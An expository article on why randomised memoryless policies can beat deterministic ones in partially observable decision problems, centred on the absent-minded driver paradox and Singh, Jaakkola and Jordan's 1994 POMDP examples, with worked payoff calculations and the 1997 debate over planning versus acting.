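# Memoryless random policies and the absent-minded driver

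## Two agents that cannot tell where they are

Decision theory and reinforcement learning both study agents that make a series of choices. When no opponent is trying to outguess it, such an agent usually gains nothing by choosing at random, because some fixed choice earns at least as much. An agent without memory can be an exception. If it acts only on what it sees at the moment, and several situations look the same to it, choosing at random can earn more than any fixed rule. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed this in 1994 for programs that learn from reward, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) separately introduced the idea to economists in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, using the story of a driver who cannot remember which exits he has passed.

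### States, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the agent sees the state *s* of its environment and picks an action *a*. It receives a reward with expected value R(s, a), and the environment moves to the next state *s′* with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that the expected reward and the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

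The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. When a problem has no end, the sum of rewards could grow without limit, so theorists usually discount later rewards. The total is then R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state. A stochastic policy gives a probability for each action, and the agent draws a new action each time it acts.

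In an MDP the agent has no need of the second kind. As Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015) put the standard result, every MDP with finitely many states has a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state and earns the highest expected reward. The reason is short. Write V\*(s) for the most that the agent can expect to earn from state *s* onwards. Then

V\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ],

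where the sum runs over the possible next states. An agent that randomises in *s* earns a weighted average of the values in the brackets, and an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. Nor does the choice in one state restrict the choice in any other, so the agent can take the best action in each state separately. Memory adds nothing either, because the state already holds everything that bears on the future.

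### Different places, same view

Real sensors seldom show the whole state. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the states, actions and rewards work as before, but the agent receives only an observation, which several states may share. The usual name for this overlap is aliasing.

Suppose a hospital robot has to reach a lift halfway along a corridor, and its camera view is the same everywhere in the corridor. If the robot always drives east, it reaches the lift from the west side, but from the east side it drives into the end wall and stays there. Always driving west fails in the same way when the robot starts on the west side. A robot that picks a direction at random at each step wastes a good deal of time wandering, but it reaches the lift from either side. *State-Free Stochastic Policies*, a section of the 1996 survey of reinforcement learning by Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and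 Andrew Moore, makes the same point with an agent in a hall, which does not get stuck there forever if its actions are partly random.

The robot's rule is a memoryless policy, which chooses actions from the current observation alone. In the strict sense, such a policy is also stationary, meaning it stays the same at every time step. Singh and colleagues exclude policies that change over time because an agent can follow them only if it remembers how much time has passed.

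The robot would do better with memory than with random choices. After bumping into the east wall, it could remember to keep driving west. In general, the best policy for a POMDP depends on the complete history of observations and actions or, equivalently, on a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given that history. van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, point out that histories lengthen with time, that belief states become unwieldy when there are many hidden states, and that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of computer memory. A memoryless policy is a short table from observations to actions, so it is easy to store and run. Finding the best one is still NP-hard, though, and engineers continue to work on methods for it.

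Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that an agent that remembers everything never has a strict reason to randomise in a POMDP. Its history serves as the state does in an MDP, and for each history some single action is best. For randomising to help, the agent must lack memory as well as a full view of the state, so that it has to treat situations the same way even when they call for different actions.

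### The driver's problem

Piccione and Rubinstein's example is a minimal case with the same two ingredients. A man sits in a bar at night and plans his drive home. To get home, he has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a dangerous area and is worth 0. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, which is worth 1. The two intersections look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another. He may not use notes or any other device to keep count.

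A fixed rule gives him two options. If he always exits, he leaves at the first intersection and gets 0. If he always continues, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. He would prefer to continue once and then exit, but he can't, because he can't tell the intersections apart. A clock on the dashboard would make that plan possible and raise his payoff to 4.

Now let him randomise. Let *p* be the probability that he continues at an intersection, with a fresh draw each time. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, the second with probability p(1 − p), and drives past both with probability p². His expected payoff is

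V(p) = 0 · (1 − p) + 4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p².

The derivative, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this is its highest point, and the best payoff is V(2/3) = 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

| Probability of continuing, p | First exit (0) | Second exit (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always exit) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1 |
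| 1/2 (fair coin) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| 1 (always continue) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The driver earns more than 1 on average with any *p* strictly between 1/3 and 1, which beats both fixed rules. A fair coin gives him the best chance of getting home, 1/4, compared with 2/9 at the best *p*, 2/3. The best *p* makes up for this by lowering his risk of taking the first exit.

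How much the driver should randomize, if at all, depends on the payoffs. If home is worth *h* and the motel *m*, with the first exit still worth 0, the same calculation gives a best *p* of h/(2(h − m)), as long as this is less than 1, which requires *h* to be more than twice *m*. With home worth 4 and the motel worth 2 or more, the best policy would be to always continue, without randomizing.

V(p) is the expected payoff of the whole trip, calculated before the driver leaves the bar. The policy p = 2/3 maximizes it, and is therefore his ex ante optimal policy. This does not settle whether he should still agree with that policy once he is at an intersection.

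In game theory, an information set is a group of decision points that the decision maker cannot tell apart. The driver has one, and it contains both intersections. He also has imperfect recall, which means that he loses information he once had. By the second intersection, he no longer knows that he made a choice at the first. Absentmindedness is a form of imperfect recall in which a person can meet the same information set more than once in a single run. A card player who forgets a card he has seen has imperfect recall, but he is not absentminded if he can still tell all his decisions in the game apart. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) makes the same distinction between forgetfulness and absent-mindedness.

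An agent with a sound mind can fit any of these terms. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a traveller who pictures every intersection perfectly but cannot work out that this one is the seventeenth. Tewolde and colleagues give examples from software. Privacy rules may forbid a driving assistant to store what it has learned about the driver, and many copies of one program may run on separate phones without communicating. If we treat the copies as a single agent, it acts in one place without the information it had in another.

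### One coin at the bar, or one at each intersection

The driver's expected payoff depends on when he randomises. Suppose he tosses a coin in the bar and uses the result for the whole trip. If it lands heads, he continues at every intersection, and if it lands tails, he exits at every intersection. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, a lottery over complete plans. If heads comes up with probability *q*, he gets 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, so his expected payoff is *q*, which is at most 1. He never gets home, because neither plan leads there.

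The limit holds for any decision problem with one decision maker, whatever that person forgets. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the fixed plans' expected payoffs, so it cannot exceed the best of them. Randomising is pointless in an MDP for the same reason.

A behavioural strategy instead assigns probabilities to the actions at each information set, and the decision maker draws again every time he reaches one. The driver with p = 2/3 draws independently at each intersection, so he continues at the first and exits at the second with probability 2/9. No fixed plan can produce this sequence, and neither can a single coin toss before the drive, because each prescribes the same action at both intersections.

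Without absentmindedness this advantage disappears. Each information set then comes up at most once in a run, so the decision maker could make the draw for it in advance with the same effect. *Characterizations of Perfect Recall* shows that in this case mixed strategies are at least as powerful as behavioural ones, even if the decision maker forgets other things. The stochastic policies of reinforcement learning are behavioural, because they use a new draw at every step. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a dictionary between game theory and reinforcement learning, lists "behavioural strategy" and "policy" as names for the same object.

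### How the two problems came together

The game-theoretic work came first. Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953, but his definition of a game did not allow an information set to occur twice in one play, so it excluded the absent-minded driver. John Isbell allowed such repetition in 1957 and proved that fresh random draws get their value from absentmindedness. He pictured the decision maker as an organisation rather than a forgetful individual. Its many agents share the same interests and act on different occasions, perhaps on instructions too simple to distinguish one occasion from another. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, game theorists then largely neglected imperfect recall until the pair took it up again in the 1990s.

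The theory of reinforcement learning covered MDPs, but many real tasks have hidden states. Most earlier methods for these tasks had the program estimate the hidden state from past readings, which took a lot of computation and usually required assumptions such as knowing the number of states in advance. Singh and two colleagues asked what a program could achieve without such an estimate, and used an example with two look-alike states to show that it might have to act at random. This was a new use for stochastic policies in reinforcement learning. Others had used them to make a learning program try enough actions, but always aimed to settle on the best deterministic policy in the end.

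The 1994 paper cites zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, as a precedent. The best strategies in those games are also often random, and the paper again attributes this to hidden state, since a player doesn't know the opponent's move. The comparison is fair but limited, because a zero-sum game has an opponent who can take advantage of a predictable player, and a corridor or a highway does not. Isbell's absentminded decision maker, published 37 years earlier, was a closer precedent, but the 1994 paper cites no game theory. Piccione and Rubinstein's paper, published three years later, cites no reinforcement learning.

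A discussion on the forum LessWrong connected the two problems. In a post on 19 July 2016, *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) described the 1994 example and admitted he had thought that only other players, not the environment, could make random choice optimal. A reader asked whether the absent-minded driver was a more intuitive case of the same thing, and someone replied that the POMDP was indeed a variant of it.

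A comment under another post there, *The absent-minded variations*, fully translates the driver's problem into a decision process with five states: the two intersections and the three places where the trip can end. There are two actions, continue and exit, and a single observation, which is the same at both intersections. A memoryless policy for this process is therefore just the driver's *p*, the probability of continuing. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise treats the driver as an agent with only one memory state. In its version of the problem, the best such policy is to flip a fair coin. The formula for the driver gives the same result when the motel is worth no more than the first exit.

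## Constructed examples and proofs: when random choice helps

The example in the 1994 paper has two hidden states, 1a and 1b, which give the same observation, and two actions, A and B. In 1a, action B gives a reward of R and moves the agent to 1b, while action A gives a reward of −R and leaves it in 1a. In 1b, action A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to 1a, while action B gives a reward of −R and leaves it in 1b.

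Action A always leads to state 1a and action B to state 1b, so from the second step on, the hidden state depends only on the agent's last action. The agent earns R when it switches actions and loses R when it repeats one, but a memoryless agent does not know which action it took last.

### Four facts from one example

Singh and colleagues use this example to prove four facts. The figures below use R = 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9. An agent that can see the state always picks the right action and collects R/(1 − γ) = 10.

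Fact 1 is that confusing just two states can reduce the return by an arbitrarily large amount. There are only two deterministic memoryless policies, always A and always B. In the best case, the agent starts in the state where its one action is right. It earns R once, moves to the other state, and loses R at every step after that. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, its return is R − γR/(1 − γ) = 1 − 9 = −8, which is 18 less than if it could see the state.

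Fact 2 is that the best stochastic policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one. If the agent tosses a fair coin at each step, it is equally likely to gain or lose R, whichever state it is in. Its expected return is 0, which is R(2γ − 1)/(1 − γ) = 8 more than the lucky deterministic agent's return.

Even the best stochastic policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy that sees the state (Fact 3). Here the stochastic policy's return is 0, while the best policy that sees the state gets 10.

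Fact 4 is that the best policy may change over time. Suppose the agent alternates between A and B. If its first action is wrong, it loses R and stays where it is, but every later action is right. The return is then −R + γR/(1 − γ) = 8, compared with 10 if the first action is right.

| Policy | Return if the first action is right | Return if the first action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | −8 | −10 |
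| Fair coin at each step | 0 (expected) | 0 (expected) |
| Alternate A and B | 10 | 8 |
| State visible | 10 | does not arise |

"Arbitrarily" refers to the absolute size of these gaps. Each gap is a multiple of R, so raising R makes it as large as one likes, but so does measuring the payoffs in a smaller unit. The rewards per step are more informative. In the long run, the deterministic agent gets −R, the coin-tosser gets 0 and the agent that sees the state gets R, so tossing a coin closes half the gap between the other two. The driver's best *p* raises his payoff from 1 to 4/3, but with a clock he would get 4, so randomizing closes only a ninth of his gap.

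The proofs of Facts 2 and 4 also need a discount factor above 0.5. Below that, the first reward outweighs all the later ones combined, so a lucky start is worth more than a good policy. Fact 2 needs this condition only because its proof assumes a lucky start. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, a fixed action earns 0 on average at the first step and −R at every later step, so the coin is better at any discount factor above 0.

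In Fact 3, the best stochastic policy has a return of exactly 0 when both starting states are equally likely. An agent that always starts in 1a can get about 0.03 by choosing B with probability 0.53, but this doesn't affect the argument.

The example does not need a fixed action to trap the agent in one state forever. Singh and colleagues add a tiny probability that the agent changes state even after a wrong action, so no policy leaves it stuck forever. The returns change as little as one likes, so all four facts still hold.

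### Why the payoff curve bends

The two-state agent's average reward per step shows what its problem has in common with the driver's. Neither original paper contains the following calculation or comparison.

Let the agent choose A with probability *q* at every step. It is in 1a whenever its last action was A, so in the long run it spends a share *q* of its time there. Its expected reward is R(1 − 2q) in 1a and R(2q − 1) in 1b. The average is therefore

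q · R(1 − 2q) + (1 − q) · R(2q − 1) = −R(2q − 1)².

This is −R for either fixed action and rises to 0 at q = 1/2. With R = 1 it expands to 4q − 4q² − 1, similar in form to the driver's 4p − 3p². Both curves peak between the fixed rules because the agent uses one probability at several points of the same run but would do best to act differently at those points. The two-state agent needs its present action to differ from its last one, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). The driver needs to continue and then exit, which happens with probability p(1 − p). Both products are zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

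Suppose the driver could use a different probability at each intersection, continuing with probability p₁ at the first and p₂ at the second. His payoff would be 4p₁(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂ = 4p₁ − 3p₁p₂. With either probability fixed, the payoff is a straight line in the other, so it is highest at one end. The best choice is p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, which takes him home for certain. The payoff becomes a curve, 4p₁ − 3p₁², only when he has to set p₁ = p₂.

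Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, prove more generally that the expected discounted reward is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities. They also prove that if only the choice at one observation varies, the degree of these polynomials is at most the number of states that can produce that observation. When there is only one such state, the reward is a ratio of two linear functions. As the agent shifts probability from one action to another, such a ratio only rises, only falls or stays level, so some deterministic choice is optimal. With two such states, the degree can be two, and the reward can then peak at a mix of actions.

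### Isbell's theorem

Piccione and Rubinstein include a proof of Isbell's 1957 result that, in a decision problem without absentmindedness, for any behavioural strategy there is a deterministic strategy that earns at least as much. Absentmindedness is therefore the only kind of forgetting that can make random choice worthwhile.

To prove it, take any behavioural strategy, pick one information set and leave the probabilities everywhere else as they are. Without absentmindedness, the decision maker makes this choice at most once in a run. The expected payoff therefore has the form

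c + b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + bₙgₙ,

where bᵢ is the probability of action *i* at this information set and the numbers *c* and gᵢ do not depend on these probabilities. Moving all the probability to the action with the largest *g* cannot lower the sum. The decision maker can then do the same at the next information set, and so on until no random choices are left. The proof breaks down for the driver because he may use *p* twice in one trip, which puts a p² into his payoff.

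Other kinds of forgetting therefore give no reason to randomise. Someone who puts a key in one of two drawers and later forgets which one he used has imperfect recall. He still doesn't need to choose at random, because he can decide in advance always to put the key in the left drawer and look for it there.

Conversely, in any problem with absentmindedness, some choice of payoffs makes a random strategy better than every deterministic one. Such a problem has a run that passes through the same information set twice, with a different action each time. Give this run a payoff of 1 and all others 0. No deterministic strategy can produce the run, but any strategy that gives every action a positive probability sometimes will. In the driver's problem, the run is to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second.

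The converse lets us choose the payoffs, so it shows only that absentmindedness can make randomising worthwhile. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) overstates this by saying that absentmindedness requires randomisation. When the motel is worth 2 or more, the driver is still absentminded, but his best policy is to continue every time. The other half of the theorem, that a single player without absentmindedness always has an optimal deterministic strategy, holds for any payoffs. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) states it in the same general form.

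### Adding a clock

A memoryless agent with a clock chooses its action from the current observation and the number of steps so far. Each of its information sets is a pair of a time and an observation. No pair occurs twice in a run, even if an observation does, because the time is always different. The agent is therefore not absentminded, and by Isbell's theorem, for any finite number of steps, some deterministic rule is optimal even when random rules are allowed.

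This holds even though the clock does not reveal the hidden state. The hospital robot still could not detect which side of the lift it was on, but it could drive east for the time it takes to cross the whole corridor and then turn west. It would reach the lift from either starting side without any random choices.

Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, extend the result to endless runs with discounting. They imagine a designer who chooses a rule for every time step before the run begins. The designer doesn't observe the run, but can calculate how likely each combination of hidden state and observation is at each step. The best achievable return is a convex function of the rule for the current step (it curves upwards or is straight), so it is highest at a corner of the set of possible rules, and the corners are the deterministic rules. Sinha and Mahajan also point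 out that control theorists would class this as a decentralised problem, in which several controllers act on different information, although there is only one decision maker. This is similar to Isbell's picture of an organisation with many agents.

An obvious objection to the 1994 example also relies on the clock. Alternating between A and B is deterministic and far better than tossing a coin, so there seems to be no reason to toss one. A reader raised this under the LessWrong post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal*, and the reply was that alternating is "deterministic, but not memoryless". Alternating is worth 8 or 10, though another commenter thought it was worth 0, the same as the coin.

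The answer is correct, because to alternate, the agent must know its last action or whether the step number is odd or even. Seeing the rewards would not be enough. A reward of R after action B tells the agent that it is now in 1b, but a memoryless agent loses this information by the next step. Singh and colleagues have a further reason for excluding policies that change over time. Allowing memory would require them to allow methods that use it to estimate the hidden state, and it would then be unclear what such policies gained.

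Still, the objection shows that a single bit of memory is enough here. Singh and colleagues admit that their restriction to stationary policies is somewhat arbitrary, since its only justification is that it saves computation. The case for random choice is stronger when even one bit is unavailable, as with separate copies of a program that share neither a clock nor a record of one another's actions.

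Randomness is not always a substitute for a clock. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, describe an agent that moves along the states 1, 2, 3 and so on but sees only whether the current state is odd or even. One action is right in states 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with the gaps growing by one each time, and the other is right everywhere else. A right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while a wrong one gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to state 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best deterministic memoryless policy has a return of 4.022 out of a possible 10. Sinha and Mahajan estimate by simulation that the best stochastic policy has about the same return.

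A clock helps much more in this problem, even one that repeatedly resets to zero. Sinha and colleagues searched all deterministic policies that repeat after a fixed number of steps. The best policy with a period of three earns 7.479, and the best with a period of nine earns 9.607. A longer period is not always better, because a three-step pattern does not fit into a four-step cycle. The best policy with a period of four earns only 6.184.

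### How much randomness is enough

An agent with neither memory nor a clock may have to randomise, but Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015) prove in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* that the amount it needs is limited. A deterministic policy has one positive action probability for each observation. Some optimal memoryless policy has at most |U|(|A| − 1) more, where |U| is the number of aliased observations (those that more than one state can produce) and |A| is the number of actions. This limit does not depend on the rewards. It is zero when no observations are aliased, as in an MDP, so some optimal memoryless policy is then deterministic.

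One of their examples reaches the limit. It has *n* states that all look the same and *n* actions, with a different action right in each state. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to a random state, while any other action gives a reward of −1 and leaves it where it is. An agent that never tries one of the actions eventually gets stuck in the state where that action is right, and receives −1 at every step from then on. The best memoryless policy chooses among all *n* actions with equal probability.

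Under this policy, the agent needs *n* tries on average to hit the right action, so over *n* steps it earns 1 and loses n − 1, an average of 2/n − 1 per step. That is 0 for two actions, −0.5 for four and −0.8 for ten. A fixed action averages −1 in the long run and an agent that sees the state averages 1, so randomising always helps here, but it closes only 1/n of the gap.

Their other example is a maze in which the agent senses only the walls around it and can move in four directions. The goal is cell 13, which gives a reward of 1 and sends the agent back to the start. Cells 3 and 9 look the same, and an agent that always moves in the same direction in both never reaches the goal. The agent therefore has to choose between east and west at random. Two of the maze's observations are ambiguous, so the limit is 2 × 3 = 6 extra positive probabilities, compared with 30 for a policy that randomises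 over all four directions everywhere.

Montúfar and Rauh (2017) show in *Geometry of Policy Improvement* that if at most *k* states can produce an observation, the agent never needs to randomise among more than *k* actions when it sees that observation. With two hidden states and ten actions, for instance, two actions are enough, whereas the earlier limit would allow all ten.

The proof starts from any policy and one observation. If the agent changes its action probabilities once, in one of the *k* states behind the observation, and then returns to its old policy, its expected return from that state is a linear function of the new probabilities. This gives *k* linear functions, one for each state. Some choice of probabilities that uses at most *k* actions does at least as well as the old probabilities on all *k* functions. The agent can then adopt such a choice permanently at every observation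 without lowering its return from any starting state.

These *k* actions need not be those the agent would choose if it could see the state. Montúfar and colleagues give an example in which two states look the same, and each has one very good action that is very bad in the other. A third action is moderately bad in both states but leads safely out of them. An agent that cannot tell the states apart may need this third action, even though it would never use it if it could see the state.

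These results limit how much randomness an agent could need, but they do not show how often it needs any. van Zuijlen and Antunes think the comparison between deterministic and stochastic policies depends heavily on the structure of the observations. They also note that a policy with limited memory is a memoryless policy for a larger problem, in which the agent also observes the contents of its memory. The limits therefore also apply to agents that remember a little, as long as two situations can still look the same to them.

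### Where the two problems differ

The driver's trip ends after at most two decisions, and his payoff is a single number. The two-state agent never stops, so comparing its policies requires a rule for combining its rewards. With discounting, the best probability can depend on where the agent starts, as it did in Fact 3. The 1994 paper argues for using the average reward per step instead.

The driver can calculate his best *p* before he leaves the bar because he already knows the road and the payoffs. The program Singh and colleagues have in mind is not given the rewards or the transition probabilities and has to learn from experience how to act, so it cannot work out in advance that a fair coin is best.

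## Arguments about what the agent should believe when it acts

In the bar, the driver decides to continue with probability 2/3. If he reconsiders when he reaches an intersection, he has to consider which intersection it is. That question didn't arise in the bar, and his answer may lead him to drop the plan.

### The driver changes his mind

Without random choices, the driver's best rule is to always continue, for a payoff of 1. A driver who follows this rule passes both intersections on every trip, so when he finds himself at one, he gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting would then be worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2, so he wants to exit. But if his rule is to exit, he must be at the first intersection, and he should continue. Piccione and Rubinstein find this conflict paradoxical because his preferences have not changed since he was at the bar, and he knew all along that he would reach an intersection.

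Randomising does not remove the conflict. With p = 2/3, the driver reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, a share of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 of the intersections he meets are first ones, so he believes with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. Now suppose he assumes that any new *p* he picks will apply at both intersections. The rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p² from the first intersection and 4 − 3p from the second, so he expects

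0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

His expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to the plan. But a driver who always continues with probability 1/3 earns an average of 1 per trip, less than the 4/3 he would average under the plan.

He would also revise p = 1/3. With that *p* he reaches the second intersection less often, so he becomes more confident that he is at the first and now prefers 1/2. The next revision takes him to 5/12. The revisions converge to p = 4/9, the only plan he would not want to change, which has an expected payoff of 32/27, about 1.19.

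Even if the driver keeps p = 2/3, he values his trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 on the road. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) report Grove and Halpern's point that in the bar he would consider 4/3 a fair offer to give up the trip, but at an intersection he would refuse it. The two values differ because a trip that reaches both intersections counts once in the first and twice in the second.

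It is sometimes right to count a trip twice if it reaches both intersections. In an example from *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, a trip ends at the first exit with probability 1/2, at the second with probability 1/4 and at the end of the road with probability 1/4. A $30 lottery ticket pays $100 if the trip goes all the way. A passenger who buys one ticket before the start loses $5 on average. A passenger who buys a ticket at every intersection gains $5 on average, because he buys two tickets on each trip that reaches the second intersection, and only those trips can win.

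The driver's payoff, however, comes only once per trip. A commenter on Wei Dai's LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* calculated that if the driver's belief varies with the *p* he is considering, his expected payoff at an intersection is (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. The commenter pointed out that this expected payoff is the right figure for bets offered separately at each intersection, but the wrong one to maximise when choosing *p*.

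### Changing only the present choice

Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a way of reasoning under which the original plan survives. In their "modified multiself" approach, the driver treats himself at the other intersection as a separate person who will continue with probability 2/3 whatever he does now. If he exits, he gets 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, so he expects 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first intersection, his other self gets him home with probability 1/3 and to the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. He therefore expects 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 1 = 8/5 from continuing as well. Since the two actions are equally good, he has no reason to depart from p = 2/3. (Piccione and Rubinstein once give the surviving plan as "exit with probability 2/3", a slip for 1/3.)

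Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, think this is the only correct analysis and conclude that there is no paradox. They argue that the driver can decide only what he does at the intersection where he is, not what he does at the other one.

| How the driver reasons at an intersection | Resulting p | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| New p applies at both, belief stays at 0.6 | 1/3 | 1 |
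| Same, revised until nothing changes | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| New p applies at both, visit-frequency belief varies with p | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Only the present choice changes | 2/3 (no reason to change) | 4/3 |

Piccione and Rubinstein did not think this settled the matter. Aumann and colleagues had called control over the other intersection a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked in reply what process would convince a driver that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They found some intuitive appeal in both assumptions and considered neither universally valid.

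They also think the paradox is strongest when the driver cannot randomize, and here the modified approach does not help. If he plans to continue, he prefers to exit, as before. If he plans to exit, he must be at the first intersection, and continuing once would get him home because his other self would exit at the second. He would therefore want to deviate from either fixed rule, although always continuing is plainly better than always exiting.

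Taking the two selves literally causes another difficulty. Itzhak Gilboa modelled the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first. The game has an equilibrium in which both continue with probability 2/3, but also one in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. In the second equilibrium, they get home whenever the agent who continues acts first, so the expected payoff is 2. An absent-minded driver cannot achieve this, because he would need to know which agent he is.

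Piccione and Rubinstein's reply contains a further test. Suppose a program chooses for the driver at each intersection and then offers to replace itself, from that point on, with one that continues with some stated probability. If that probability is 1/3, the driver should accept according to the calculation above, which seems odd if the original program was rational. But the offer also changes the decision problem, because a replaced program carries information from one intersection to the next. The driver would raise his average payoff from 1.333 to 1.375 by accepting at random one time in four. A planner in the bar who knew about the offers would also recommend accepting some of them, so the test does not show that planning and acting conflict.

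Other contributors to the 1997 debate made different assumptions about what the driver can control or when he may reconsider, and most reached p = 2/3. Barton Lipman described the assumption that leads to p = 4/9. Milano and Perea later proposed two more resolutions. In one of them, the driver first reasons about how absent-minded he is and then decides.

### What an observation is worth

Singh and colleagues form beliefs about hidden states in nearly the same way as the driver, though for a different purpose. They want to say how much an observation is worth under a given policy. Each hidden state *s* has an ordinary value V(s), the discounted reward the agent can expect from there onwards. They define the value of an observation X as

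V(X) = Σ P(s | X) V(s),

where P(s | X) is the long-run share of the times the agent sees X on which it is in *s*. The driver's 0.6 is the same kind of share, with many separate trips in place of one endless run.

These shares depend on the policy, so changing the policy changes both the value of each hidden state and how often the agent is in it. This affects the idea of a best policy, as two more of the paper's numbered facts show.

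Fact 5 is that there may be no single policy that is best for every observation. In the example, the agent makes its only choice at the first observation. One action gives a reward of 100 immediately and leads to a hidden state where the next reward is −100. The other action gives −100 and leads to a hidden state where the next reward is 100. Both hidden states produce the second observation. Taking the first action more often raises the value of the first observation, because the later −100 is discounted, but it lowers the value of the second observation, because the agent is then more often in the state where the next reward is −100.

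Fact 6 is that there may also be no single policy that is best for every hidden state, even if we judge each state separately. For example, chance might send the agent to one of two states it can't tell apart, where action A is better in the first and action B is better in the second. Making A more likely then helps in the first state and hurts in the second.

An MDP has a policy that is best from every state at once. When states are hidden, there may be no such policy, so someone has to decide which states matter most. Singh and colleagues consider weighting each observation by the probability that the agent starts with it, but object that this gives the start too much importance in a run that never ends. They prefer to weight each observation by how often the agent sees it.

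With these weights, the discount factor γ doesn't affect which policy is best (Fact 7). Let W be the weighted value and ρ the average reward per step. The long-run distribution over hidden states doesn't change after one step, so W = ρ + γW, and therefore W = ρ/(1 − γ). The policy with the highest W is thus the one with the highest average reward. Singh and colleagues recommend average reward when states are hidden because discounting makes it hard to define a best policy.

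Average reward also has drawbacks. In the Fact 5 example, every policy averages 0 per step, so the measure cannot rank them. Suppose also that the driver repeated his trip forever, with each intersection taking one time step. His average reward per step would be V(p)/(1 + p), which is highest at p = 0.53, the same figure the commenter found. This is below 2/3 because dividing by the number of steps favours shorter trips. If he wants the most from each trip, he should still use p = 2/3.

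### The slope of the payoff curve

The driver's plan remains optimal under the modified approach, and Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the same is true of any ex ante optimal policy in a finite decision problem. An agent that follows such a policy and bases its beliefs on visit frequencies cannot gain by changing only its present choice. Decision theorists would call this causal reasoning, because the agent evaluates an action only by what it causes.

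To see why, suppose the agent takes action *a* slightly more often, and action *b* slightly less often, whenever it sees a certain observation. To first order, the change in its expected payoff is the sum, over the states behind that observation, of

(visit frequency of the state) × (payoff from *a* there − payoff from *b* there).

Each payoff assumes that the agent returns to its old policy afterwards. The causal reasoner calculates the same sum, apart from a positive constant that turns frequencies into probabilities. If the sum were positive and the agent sometimes chose *b*, a small shift towards *a* would improve the policy, so the policy could not have been optimal.

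For the driver, let *a* be continuing and *b* exiting. At the first intersection, which he reaches once per trip, continuing is worth 4 − 3p and exiting 0. At the second, which he reaches *p* times per trip on average, continuing is worth 1 and exiting 4. The sum is

(4 − 3p) + p(1 − 4) = 4 − 6p,

which is the derivative of V(p) = 4p − 3p². It is zero at p = 2/3, where the driver is indifferent.

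Tewolde and colleagues prove a more complete version, in which the policies that pass this test are exactly those that meet the standard first-order conditions for a maximum of the expected payoff. Programs can therefore look for these policies with gradient methods.

Policy-gradient learning does this without any beliefs about location. The program runs its policy many times and multiplies each run's payoff by a sum with one term for each action taken. For the driver, the term is 1/p for continuing and −1/(1 − p) for exiting. Runs that end at the first exit contribute nothing because their payoff is 0. Runs that end at home contribute 4 · p(1 − p) · [1/p − 1/(1 − p)] = 4 − 8p to the average, and runs that end at the motel contribute p² · 2/p = 2p. The total is again 4 − 6p. Situations that come up more often add more terms, which replaces the weighting by the driver's probabilities of 0.6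 and 0.4.

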